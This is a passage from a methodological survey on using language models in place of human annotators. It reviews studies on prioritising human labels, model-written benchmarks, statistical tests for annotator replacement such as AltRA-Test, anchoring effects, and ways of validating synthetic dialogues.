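The labelling model gives a probability p that a certain person prefers answer A, and μ is the average probability from three other models. The score estimates the squared error of p, treating μ as the truth.

| Labelling model (p) | Other models (μ) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The comparison in the last row goes to a person first, because the labelling model is confident but the other models disagree with it. A method that considered only the labelling model's uncertainty would choose the middle row and miss this likely mistake. Ding and colleagues also give extra weight to people whose preferences the labels have represented poorly so far, and developers can favour a particular group.

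The researchers measured how well the trained model predicted people's choices. With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on model labels alone and training on true labels alone. Selecting by uncertainty closed 40% to 49% of the gap, and the best competing method closed 50% to 59%. In absolute terms, the method outperformed that competitor by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

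Changing who received priority made less difference than changing which comparisons the method chose. Doubling the weight of a random tenth of the people gave that group over a third of the true labels and made its training labels clearly more accurate. But in the two datasets where Ding and colleagues trained a model after varying the priorities, no measure of the model's predictions changed by more than 0.13 points.

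These training experiments used simulated people whose preferences a model had generated. The results therefore show that the method can find labels that differ from a known answer, but not that it can find where human judgement matters most. Like other checks that rely on disagreement between models, the method also misses mistakes that all the models share.

Checking suspect labels can also help outside preference data. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o criticised its own labels and people corrected those most likely to be wrong. If a model mislabelled 20% of the items and the critic were perfect, people would need to check only that 20%. GPT-4o missed some errors, so systems trained on the corrected data were still slightly worse than those trained on human labels. Adding a 10% buffer to the number of items people checked nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and reduced it on the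 other two.

### Model-written versions of two benchmarks

Flaws matter more in a benchmark than in training data. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA. DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage, such as comparing or adding numbers, and CondaQA tests understanding of what a negated statement implies.

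In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except his guitar and car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too, so the answer changes. A model that merely associates certain words with "yes" will get at least one version wrong.

When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions written for crowd workers, it produced few valid questions. They rewrote the prompts several times, asked for eight questions per passage and used further prompts to filter out bad ones. One of the researchers then judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid, meaning that they followed the original guidelines. Edits that added a reasoning step to a DROP question were still much less reliable.

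Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared human-written and model-written material without knowing which was which. They rated 65% of the model-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. They also tended to prefer the model's work, except for the DROP edits. Gill and colleagues think this is because crowd workers interpreted the rules more freely and added their own touches.

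Writing the questions with a model cost orders of magnitude less than crowdsourcing them. But people still had to check the questions and supply the answers, and collecting 1,242 answers cost $1,744.

To compare difficulty, the researchers tested five models on only the valid questions that at least two of three people answered the same way. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and an F-score for DROP, both out of 100.

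| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Except for Llama on one measure, every model did better on the model-written questions. This included models from companies other than OpenAI, so the higher scores are not only due to GPT-4 Turbo writing questions that suit its own family. Llama did worse on the model-written questions when it had to answer a CondaQA question correctly for all four versions of a passage, succeeding on 36% of them compared with 51% of the human-written questions.

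The DROP comparison probably overstates the gap. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human questions in this comparison but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the model-written ones. The human questions came from a set that experts had chosen to edit, which may be unusually hard. The CondaQA comparison does not have this problem, because scores on the human sample were similar to scores on the full dataset. Requiring people to agree on an answer may also have removed some hard model-written questions along with the ambiguous ones.

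The order of the models changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first, but stayed the same on DROP. The change on CondaQA is weak evidence, because the model-written set had at most 59 questions, and the best and worst models were only about five questions apart.

### How valid questions can make a weak benchmark

A question is valid if it follows the rules and has a correct answer. A benchmark also has to separate stronger models from weaker ones, and only questions that some models get wrong can do that.

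Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions correctly, but model A answers 80% of hard ones correctly and model B only 40%. The table shows their expected scores on two benchmarks of 100 valid questions each.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy and 50 hard questions | 87.5 | 67.5 | 20 points |
| 90 easy and 10 hard questions | 93.5 | 89.5 | 4 points |

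With 100 questions, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who checks the second benchmark one question at a time will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in how the questions were selected. This is a failure of content validity, since the benchmark covers only the easy part of the skill it is supposed to measure.

People interpreted the rules more loosely, which may partly explain why their questions were hard. On CondaQA, human questions averaged 27 words and model-written ones 18. Gill and colleagues also suspect that breaking the task into small steps, each with its own filter, made the questions more valid but less difficult. They could have revised the prompts until the questions were hard enough, but each attempt would have needed new checks and human answers, which would use up much of the saving.

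Survey answers raise a similar problem. In *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on finding the main points in a set of answers and identifying which answers made each point. The questions were about public issues such as the voting age. Over 1,000 people wrote one set of answers, and language models wrote the other from lists of one to three points.

Models that were better at finding the main points in human answers also tended to be better at finding them in synthetic answers, with a correlation of 0.71. But the synthetic data was a poor substitute for human data when judging how well models matched points to individual answers. This may be because the generating model had the list of points before it started writing, so it could state them plainly. People explaining an opinion have no such list, and readers have to work out which points they are making.

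### Which uses tolerate missing human judgement

How much a team loses by leaving people out depends on what it needs the data for.

| Use | Tolerance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | High, if some human examples remain | The source text supplies most of what the model has to learn |
| Early training of a general assistant | Fairly high | Models and people often prefer the same answer, and synthetic data is cheap enough to use in bulk |
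| Learning what particular people or groups prefer | Low | Their own choices are what the model has to learn |
| Routine tests of simple skills | High | The questions need correct answers but do not have to be hard |
| Benchmarks for comparing strong models | Low | The hardest questions do most of the work, and checks of single questions do not reveal that they are missing |
| Estimates in research | Low without a human-labelled sample | Consistent errors can produce false findings |

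These ratings depend on human data remaining somewhere in the process. Ashok and May could see the damage from purely synthetic training data because they tested their models on human-written questions. If a team uses the same language model to write both the training data and the test, both will probably have the same gaps. The trained model can then score well without being tested on cases that people would have included.

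## Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Most teams deciding whether a model can replace their annotators calculate its accuracy or F-score against people's majority labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that there is no established threshold for judging whether such a score is high enough, for instance whether an F-score of 0.6 is sufficient.

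### Why people do not score 100% either

Suppose three people label 100 comments as sarcastic or not. They all agree on 70, and each of them is the lone dissenter on ten of the rest. Each person then matches the majority label on 90 comments, so a model that matches it on 88 is nearly as good as a human annotator. If the three people had all agreed on 97 comments and each had dissented on one, each would have matched the majority on 99, and a model that matched it on 88 would be far worse than any of them.

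Even the 90% overstates how often people agree with the majority, because each person's own label helped decide it. The model's label did not, so a fair comparison has to leave the person's label out of the majority too. On the 80 comments where the other two people agree with each other, the person matches them on 70, or 87.5%.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon and colleagues built their alternative annotator test on this idea. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items.

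1. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether her label or the model's is closer to the labels of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
2. Test whether the model is ahead or level at least as often as she is, allowing for a margin.
3. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin is 0.20 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and only 0.10 if they are crowd workers, since a team may accept a larger loss when human labels are more expensive. The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 comments the model is closer to the other annotators 10 times, the left-out person is closer 15 times, and they tie 75 times. The model is ahead or level on 85 comments and the person on 90, a shortfall of five percentage points. With so few comments,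 the true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 13 points, so the model would fail the test if the person is a crowd worker but pass if she is an expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. This is a generous way to count, because only one of the 24 combinations had to pass on each dataset.

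### Hiding a model in a crowd

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) set a different standard, a statistical Turing test that checks whether a model can take a person's place without raising or lowering the group's agreement. They replace one person's labels with the model's, recalculate Krippendorff's alpha (the chance-corrected agreement score), and repeat this for each person in turn. To see how much alpha varies by chance, they use a bootstrap, recalculating it many times on items drawn at random with repeats allowed.

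The model passes if the average alpha stays within a margin above or below the all-human value. He et al. calculate the margin by taking the difference in alpha between two separate human groups that labelled the same items and multiplying it by a fraction such as 0.5.

One study tested GPT-4o mini on 100 films that people had rated from 1 to 5 and 100 political statements that crowd workers had rated for truthfulness on a three-level scale.

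| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one person's place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one person's place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the model | Pass (p = 0.004) | Fail (p = 0.155) |

The model failed the test on the political statements even though alpha hardly changed. He and colleagues think that fact-checking requires knowledge and reasoning that the model could not reproduce, and they observed that it avoided "true" and "false" and chose the middle category instead. The pattern of labels is reasonable evidence for this explanation. The failed test does not support it, because a p-value of 0.155 means only that the data could not establish equivalence. The margin also varied so much between runs that it was sometimes close to zero.

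Each political group had 43 members, so replacing one barely changes alpha, whatever the replacement. Random labels lowered it by only 0.008 and, with a p-value of 0.092, came closer to passing than the model did. The test therefore cannot distinguish a competent annotator from a useless one on these data.

An equivalence test suits a team that wants to preserve human variation, because a model that makes the labels more uniform will fail it. If a team wants consistent labels, greater uniformity is no reason to reject a model, so the team needs a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the substitute is not worse than the original by more than a margin set in advance. The alternative annotator test is one such test.

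### Resampling the labels

Both procedures require people who have each labelled many of the same items. Crowdsourced data often don't meet this requirement, because workers may stop after a few items and many published datasets leave out who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. Their non-inferiority test, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels per item but no information about who gave them.

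1. Draw items at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each item, pick three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the model's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate alpha across all the human panels (R_h) and across all the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Calculate the adjusted gap, R_m − R_h + ε, where ε is the margin.
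6. Repeat the whole procedure many times (300 in the experiments). The model passes if the 5% quantile of the adjusted gaps, the value that only 5% of them fall below, is above zero.

For panels of three, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

If people agree at an alpha of 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha may fall to 0.56. Suppose the mixed panels average 0.59. The gap is −0.01, and adding the margin gives an adjusted gap of +0.03. If the adjusted gap has a standard deviation of 0.025 across the repetitions, its 5% quantile is about −0.01, which is below zero, so the model fails. With nearly three times as many items, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.015 and the quantile would rise to about +0.005, so the same model would pass.

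For larger panels, Omar and colleagues multiply the margin by 3/k, where k is the number of labels in the panel, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three. With panels of ten, the margin in this example would be 0.012.

A mixed panel of three contains three pairs of labels, and the model is part of two of them. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, it follows that

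R_m = (R_h + 2R_f) ÷ 3,

where R_f is the model's agreement with individual people. The mixed panel therefore makes a poor model look better than it is, since a third of the result comes from people agreeing with each other. The formula also shows how strict the margin is. A model can pass, given enough items, if it disagrees with people up to 15% more than they disagree with each other. When people agree at 0.60, the model's own agreement with them has to be above 0.54.

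Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the true label of every item and could make the model more or less accurate than the human annotators. With 200 items, models more accurate than the annotators passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time. Tasks with only two labels need more items, because chance agreement is higher and differences are harder to detect.

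The researchers chose the factor of 0.1 using the same kind of simulation, so these results partly reflect that tuning. One real dataset of small photographs with accepted correct labels provides a more independent check. People labeled these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But photographs of animals and vehicles have clear answers, so this check doesn't show how well the test works for sarcasm or persuasion.

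### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. Not every model accepts every kind of input, so there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which had the model reason step by step, the model passed in 71 pairs (35%). When they counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, it passed in 95 (47%). The larger figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several methods gives a borderline model more chances to pass by luck.

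The results depended more on the task than on the model. The table shows the easiest text task and the four tasks on which every model failed with the default prompt. The allowed loss comes from the margin formula.

| Task | Human agreement | Allowed loss | Best mixed panel | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings for restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 11 of 11 |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0 of 10 |
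| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 of 11 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0 of 11 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0 of 11 |

Only two of these failures are clear, those on persuasion and loneliness. On hate speech, the best models lost only 0.03, which is within the allowed loss, but the result was too uncertain to pass. On captions, they came close to meeting a very strict limit.

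Agreement was higher with the model than without it in 49 of the 71 passes. For a team that wants consistent labels, such a model may be a better choice than another person from the same pool.

About 100 items are often enough for this test. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110. This figure excludes models that never passed, so a team whose model fails with 100 items cannot use it to judge whether more items would help.

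The result can also depend on which test a team uses. On the nine datasets where both could run, AltRA-Test and the older alternative annotator test gave the same answer in 68 of 94 cases. On irony detection, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On judging whether chatbot conversations were safe, four models passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. These datasets have no accepted correct labels, so nobody can say which test was right. A team should therefore choose its test and margin before it sees the results.

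### Loneliness and persuasion

For the loneliness task, the same three people rated how lonely the writers of 497 Reddit posts seemed, using a five-level scale. Their agreement was 0.90, which is high for a judgement about someone's feelings. With the default prompt, the best mixed panel, which included Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 0.61. If that model used the scale in roughly the same proportions as people, its own agreement with them was about 0.47. With five labelled examples in the prompt, the best mixed panel reached 0.69, but every model still failed the test.

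Ambiguous posts cannot explain this gap, because the three annotators gave nearly the same scores. If the posts had left open how lonely their writers were, the annotators would have disagreed with one another. In the political science study by Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, models mostly made mistakes on texts that people also disagreed about.

The annotators may still have known something that the models did not, such as how to use the scale. In one post from the dataset, *Loneliness Causes and Intensity*, a woman writes that she is starting to accept she may never find a partner and just wants to wallow. Two annotators chose "not lonely" as the cause and an intensity of 2, while the third chose the lack of a romantic relationship and an intensity of 3. A newcomer could easily think the post deserved a 4. If the annotators had practised together, they may have learned to save high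 scores for more desperate posts. A model that rated every post one level higher would then constantly disagree with them, even if it understood the writers well.

Adding five examples to a prompt that had none raised the mixed panel's agreement for all 11 models, from 0.32 to 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which supports this explanation. Five posts can show a model what counts as a 2 on the scale, though they can teach it little about loneliness. The remaining gap is still large, and it could come from other unwritten conventions or from a real weakness in judging feelings. Writing the scale down in detail and repeating the test would be one way to find out. *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026), a study of caregivers' Reddit posts, did the first part by adapting the UCLA loneliness scale, an established psychological questionnaire, to social media.

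In the persuasion task, three people rated the persuasiveness of each item on a seven-level scale. Nobody rated more than two of the items in the test, so they had no chance to develop shared habits. Their agreement was only 0.31, which is plausible for a judgement that depends on the reader, since a text about taxes may sway one person and annoy another.

Human disagreement can therefore explain a low score for the models, but not one this low. Random labels in the same proportions as people's would lower the mixed panel's agreement to 0.10, about a third of the human level. With the default prompt, the three Gemini models lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.07. A model can do worse than random labels if it uses the scale very differently from people, for example by rating nearly everything as highly persuasive. Examples helped here too, raising GPT-5.6 Terra's agreement from 0.18 to 0.27.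 That is close to the human level, so much of the model's gap with people may also have come from how it used the scale.

### A pass for the crowd and a failure for one group

AltRA-Test picks the label to replace from all the annotators' labels, so larger groups have more influence on the result. In a simulation with a large and a small group that held different views, models that followed the large group usually passed, while those that faithfully followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated.

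Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3 12B) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) passed when the panels came from all the annotators. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups.

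The failures were narrow, with the 5% quantile only slightly below zero. Latinx annotators agreed with each other more than any other group did (0.25), and higher agreement means a smaller margin. With 13 tests per model, an occasional failure is also likely by chance, though chance is a less convincing explanation when three models fail in the same group. These failures are a good reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators before using the models, but they do not establish that the models misjudge what this group considers unsafe.

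A team that cares about variation but has no information about groups could use an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. This version requires far more data. In simulations with 300 items, models exactly as accurate as people passed only 52% of the time.

### When a pass means little

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a useless model can pass when people hardly agree. When human agreement is 0.05, random labels lower the mixed panel's agreement by only about 0.03, while the margin allows a loss of 0.095. In simulations, random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

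Five of their own 20 datasets fall below that level. In one of these, people rated artificial speech with an agreement of 0.05, and all seven audio models passed with their best prompts. These passes count toward the total of 95. On DICES, agreement was also below 0.2 within eight of the 13 groups, so a pass in one of those eight is weak evidence that the model understands that group's view of safety.

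Annotators can agree on a mistake, so high agreement does not show that their labels are correct. If every annotator labels a deadpan joke as sincere and the model does too, agreement is perfect and the model passes. If only the model labels it as a joke, replacing an annotator with the model lowers agreement. A better pool of annotators can reveal such errors, which no test on the same labels can detect.

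AltRA-Test also uses only one label per item from the model, so it does not check whether repeated runs would reproduce the disagreement among human annotators. A model can pass the test and still make errors that cluster in one kind of text and distort a research estimate. Researchers need human labels to correct for those errors, which is a different use from testing the model.

### Why people must label before they see the model's answer

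All these tests assume that people judged independently of the model. But to save time, a team may show annotators the model's labels and ask them to correct mistakes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on how this affects the labels, with 410 crowd workers and over 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 quotations from group discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators decided which of 20 labels, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of friends and family, applied to each quotation. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quotation under each condition. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with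 suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with discussions from Boston.

In the New York experiment, annotators took 66 to 91 seconds per quotation with suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They did about as well as people who didn't on test questions with widely agreed answers, so the suggestions don't seem to have made them stop reading.

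Annotators still adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. The researchers link this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer they see.

Suppose people working alone would agree with a model on 70 of 100 quotations. If they see the model's labels first and accept half of the 30 they would otherwise have disagreed with, agreement rises to 85, although the model hasn't changed. In a replacement test, seeing the labels would also make people agree more with each other. The human panel would look more reliable and the model's labels would seem closer to the panel's, so a model that should fail could pass.

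Some of the accepted suggestions may have been improvements, since a person can overlook a theme and recognise it once someone points it out. This experiment had no independent standard for distinguishing such cases from simple deference. A team that wants the benefit of suggestions can still collect a separate sample from people who have seen none, and use only that sample for the test.

Hiding the suggestions may not be enough if annotators consult a chatbot themselves. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for their tasks. A test that relied on such workers' labels would partly compare one model with another.

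### Checking labels without people

Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, thinks human labels are often too unreliable to serve as the standard, and proposes a test that doesn't use them. If a label captures something important about a text, a model should be able to use it to write similar texts.

1. The model labels a text, for example a news article about falling cryptocurrency prices, which it calls negative.
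2. It then writes 100 negative passages of the same kind and length on the same subject.
3. A program measures how similar the original is to these passages on average, using embeddings.
4. The model writes further negative passages, and the program measures their similarity to the 100 in the same way. The label fails if the original scores lower than 95% of these passages.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the article's label scored 0.605, above the threshold of 0.591, so it passed. In another example, the model wrongly answered that a passage from a bank's annual report discussed investments. That label scored 0.55, below the threshold of 0.59, so the test rejected it.

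Hansen adds two checks because the model is judging its own work. At least 90% of the time, the model must give its own passages the label it wrote them for, and passages written for different labels must be distinguishable. A team can use the first check to find out that a category is too vague for the model, without paying for human labels. When the sentiment scale had five levels, the model recognised its own "mostly negative" passages only 5% to 7% of the time in two of the examples.

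The second check is much weaker. Its threshold comes from comparing newly written passages for the same two labels, so it will usually succeed no matter how similar the two sets are. For the bank report, the check counted "mostly negative" and "negative" as separate labels even though their passages had a similarity of 0.639, higher than the 0.620 between the original report and the "negative" passages.

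Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss a model that confused positive and negative when labelling and made the opposite mistake when writing, but considers this very unlikely. The test could also miss a more ordinary mistake. Suppose a model takes a deadpan thank-you for a useless present as sincere. The sincere thank-you messages it then writes will probably resemble the original, because that resemblance is what misled it. Its own sarcastic messages may be more obvious, so it can tell the two kinds apart and still mislabel the real message. The test relies on real writers expressing sarcasm, or loneliness, in the way the model would.

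Hansen compared the test with labels from five to eight people, mostly business and economics students, on sentences from financial news. The test approved 82% of the model's labels where the people had all agreed and 68% where they had agreed less. The model matched the human labels 92% and 65% of the time, respectively. The two methods can have similar totals but approve different labels, and in some cases the test approved a positive or negative label where people had chosen neutral. Hansen argues that several of these sentences could move a share price, so the model may have been right. She bases this on her own reading of selected examples. Judgments from experts who did not know which label came from the model would have been stronger evidence.

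The method also requires the model to write the material, so it cannot be used if, for example, a model can recognise hate speech but refuses to produce it. The method is probably most useful before human annotation begins, for finding labels that the model cannot apply consistently even to its own writing.

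## Checking synthetic dialogues against human judgement

The replacement tests for labels do not work for synthetic dialogues, because the same phone call could continue naturally in many ways, with no single right version. Researchers therefore use four less direct checks.

| Check | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | People score dialogues, for example for realism | Faults that show only across many dialogues, such as too little variety |
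| Guessing | People try to pick out the real dialogues | Differences that people do not notice |
| Statistical comparison | A program compares the dialogues with a real collection, or learns to tell them apart | Features nobody measured, and whether a difference matters |
| Training test | A model learns from the synthetic dialogues and then faces real ones | Unrealistic features that do not affect the task |

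### Ratings of cyberbullying conversations

Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, compared model-written conversations about bullying with ones teenagers produced in role-play sessions. Three experts rated 99 excerpts of 20 messages each without knowing where they came from. Llama's conversations averaged 4.36 and the teenagers' 4.38 on a five-point scale for realism.

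The experts also rated how plausibly the bully, the victim and their supporters behaved. Grok scored 4.71 and the teenagers 4.51, although the profanity rate of Grok's bullies was 38%, compared with 9% for the teenagers playing bullies. An exaggerated bully may fit readers' idea of the role better. Llama's bullies swore about as much as the real ones, but their supporters swore less than half as much, a difference that a reader of 20 messages would hardly notice.

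A statistical comparison can be misleading too. Kazemi and colleagues used a program to score how abusive the messages were and tracked the score through the conversations. Among the teenagers, abuse was high early, peaked again around the middle and then declined. Grok's pattern tended to run the other way, with a correlation of −0.33, yet the Jensen–Shannon divergence was only 0.007, which indicates a close match.

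The divergence was low because it compares the share of abuse in each part of a conversation. Suppose 40% of the abuse in real conversations comes in the first third, 33% in the second and 27% in the last, and synthetic conversations reverse the order. The correlation is almost −1, but the divergence is only about 0.02. The divergence also stays the same if the synthetic speakers are three times as abusive throughout.

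### Guessing which dialogue is real

In a guessing test, people usually see one real and one synthetic dialogue, so they are right half the time by chance. If they recognise a share d of the pairs and guess on the rest, their accuracy is

a = d + (1 − d) ÷ 2, and therefore d = 2a − 1.

*OSynth* (2026) describes such a test with excerpts from workplace meetings. The 24 raters were right 56% of the time, which means they recognised about 13% of the pairs. They were correct on about 80% of a control set of deliberately cruder synthetic meetings. Without this control, a score near 50% could just mean the raters were careless.

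A score near 50% is also weak evidence if it comes from too few judgements. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to tell real users of coding assistants from simulated ones and were right 54% of the time. The researchers called the two generally indistinguishable because the 95% confidence interval included 50%. But the interval extended to 59.5%, so the annotators might have recognised almost a fifth of the pairs and guessed the rest. The calculation also treated all 312 judgements as independent, although they covered only 156 pairs.

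Low agreement between raters is even weaker evidence that synthetic dialogues sound natural. *IP-Dialog* (2025) interprets it that way, but raters who misunderstand the task or lose interest will also disagree.

Programs can detect differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) used 557 pairs of text chats in which a person had questioned a human and an AI system. The questioners identified the human 55% of the time. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on labelled examples from the same collection, was right 78% of the time, and the commercial detector GPTZero was right 89% of the time. A classifier that used only word frequencies did no better than chance, so the difference was not just in vocabulary.

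When the AI system played a laid-back student, people guessed correctly only 40% of the time. In a guessing test, a score well below 50% should also count as evidence of a difference.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people identified human social media discussions 61% of the time. Their accuracy rose with the length of the discussion up to a point, but fell to about chance at 16 posts, perhaps because readers lost focus.

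### Classifiers and suitable real data

A classifier trained to separate real from synthetic dialogues combines many small clues. Mehri and colleagues gave a simple classifier their descriptions of how users behaved, and it distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to 99.6% accuracy. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to show that fine-tuning had made their simulated searchers much more humanlike.

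A classifier may score highly at separating real from synthetic dialogues because of a harmless difference between them. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) concerns dialogues in which an assistant has to work out which object a person means. The researchers had deliberately generated more of the complex cases, and a classifier separated real from synthetic dialogues with an AUC of 0.70. They then compared only dialogues of similar complexity, and also measured how well the classifier separated two random halves of the real data. These two AUCs differed by at most 0.09, so most of the original gap came from the choice of cases.

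The real conversations must be comparable to the synthetic ones. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental health crises, compared its simulated patients with 50 real conversations in which users spoke aloud to another AI system. If the simulated patients write the way people type, some of the measured distance will come from the difference between speech and writing.

### Fifty real and fifty synthetic consultations

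Experts and a model reached very different results in a study of conversations with heart patients. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) started from 256 recorded conversations in which hospital staff gathered information before a consultation. One agent played patients with varied symptoms, moods and ways of speaking, and another asked the questions that clinical guidelines require. After automatic checks and revisions, the researchers had 9,714 synthetic dialogues.

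Three experts and a language model, DeepSeek-V2, then scored 50 real and 50 synthetic dialogues from 1 to 10. They used four criteria: whether speakers kept to their roles, whether the questions followed the proper clinical order, whether the facts stayed consistent, and the quality of the text. The table shows the range of average scores across these criteria.

| Judge | Real dialogues | Synthetic dialogues |
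|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 9.67 to 10 | 7.51 to 8.49 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.78 to 9.18 | 8.40 to 9.06 |

The experts clearly separated the two groups, while the model gave them almost the same scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the model missed subtle faults. They also report strong agreement between the experts and the model (measured by Cohen's kappa), which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

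The experts' scores may exaggerate the gap. The researchers do not mention hiding from the experts which dialogues were real, and an expert who knows that a patient is artificial may look harder for mistakes. But the researchers had removed small talk and fillers such as "um" from the real transcripts, so the experts could not mark the synthetic patients down for lacking them.

In another part of the study, human raters compared the same system with five weaker versions of it and scored it between 9.17 and 9.56. They apparently found its dialogues excellent next to poorer synthetic ones, but much less so next to real ones. DeepSeek-V2 gave the system similar scores in that comparison, so a team that left out the real dialogues would have concluded that people and the model agreed.

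The synthetic dialogues also varied less in length than the real ones. They averaged about 42 turns with a standard deviation of 4, while the real ones averaged 34 with a standard deviation of 12. The synthetic set lacks the very short and very long conversations that occur in a hospital. Even a perfect rater would have missed this when judging dialogues one at a time, because each synthetic dialogue has a believable length.

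### Unrealistic dialogues that still help

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned three models to ask the questions themselves. The share of important medical information collected rose from 16% to 47% for one model and from 29% to 45% for another, but fell from 36% to 23% for the third. Both the training and test sets mixed real and synthetic dialogues. If the researchers used their whole collection, more than 97% of the test dialogues were synthetic, so the gains may not carry over to real patients.

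*EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance crews, provides better evidence because its test dialogues were all real. The researchers generated over 4,400 conversations between medics, patients and bystanders from real patient records. They did the same with NoteChat, an earlier method for writing medical dialogues. An emergency medical professional and two language models judged whether each utterance sounded natural. The researchers then trained a small model on each collection to name the patient's condition and tested both models on 60 real conversations.

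| Training dialogues | Natural, according to the professional | Natural, according to the models | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 real | not rated | not rated | 64% |
| NoteChat | 35% | 78% | 75% |
| EMSDialog | 91% | 90% | 78% |
| EMSDialog and 89 real | not rated | not rated | 82% |

The professional found only about a third of NoteChat's utterances natural, yet training on its dialogues gave better results than training on real conversations. NoteChat had about 50 times as many dialogues. The 89 real ones also covered only five conditions, while the test covered nine, so a model trained on them had no examples of at least four. Dialogues in which the medic talks like a textbook can still include the facts that point to a stroke, but they would be less useful for teaching a trainee medic how to talk.

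### When a model judges model-written text

A language model tends to write what is typical of its training text. If a model with similar training judges the result, it may miss the ways the dialogue differs from what people would have said. The problem gets worse when developers use model judges both to select or revise dialogues and to evaluate them. Li and colleagues revised their dialogues using the same four criteria that they later gave DeepSeek-V2, although a different model scored the dialogues during revision.

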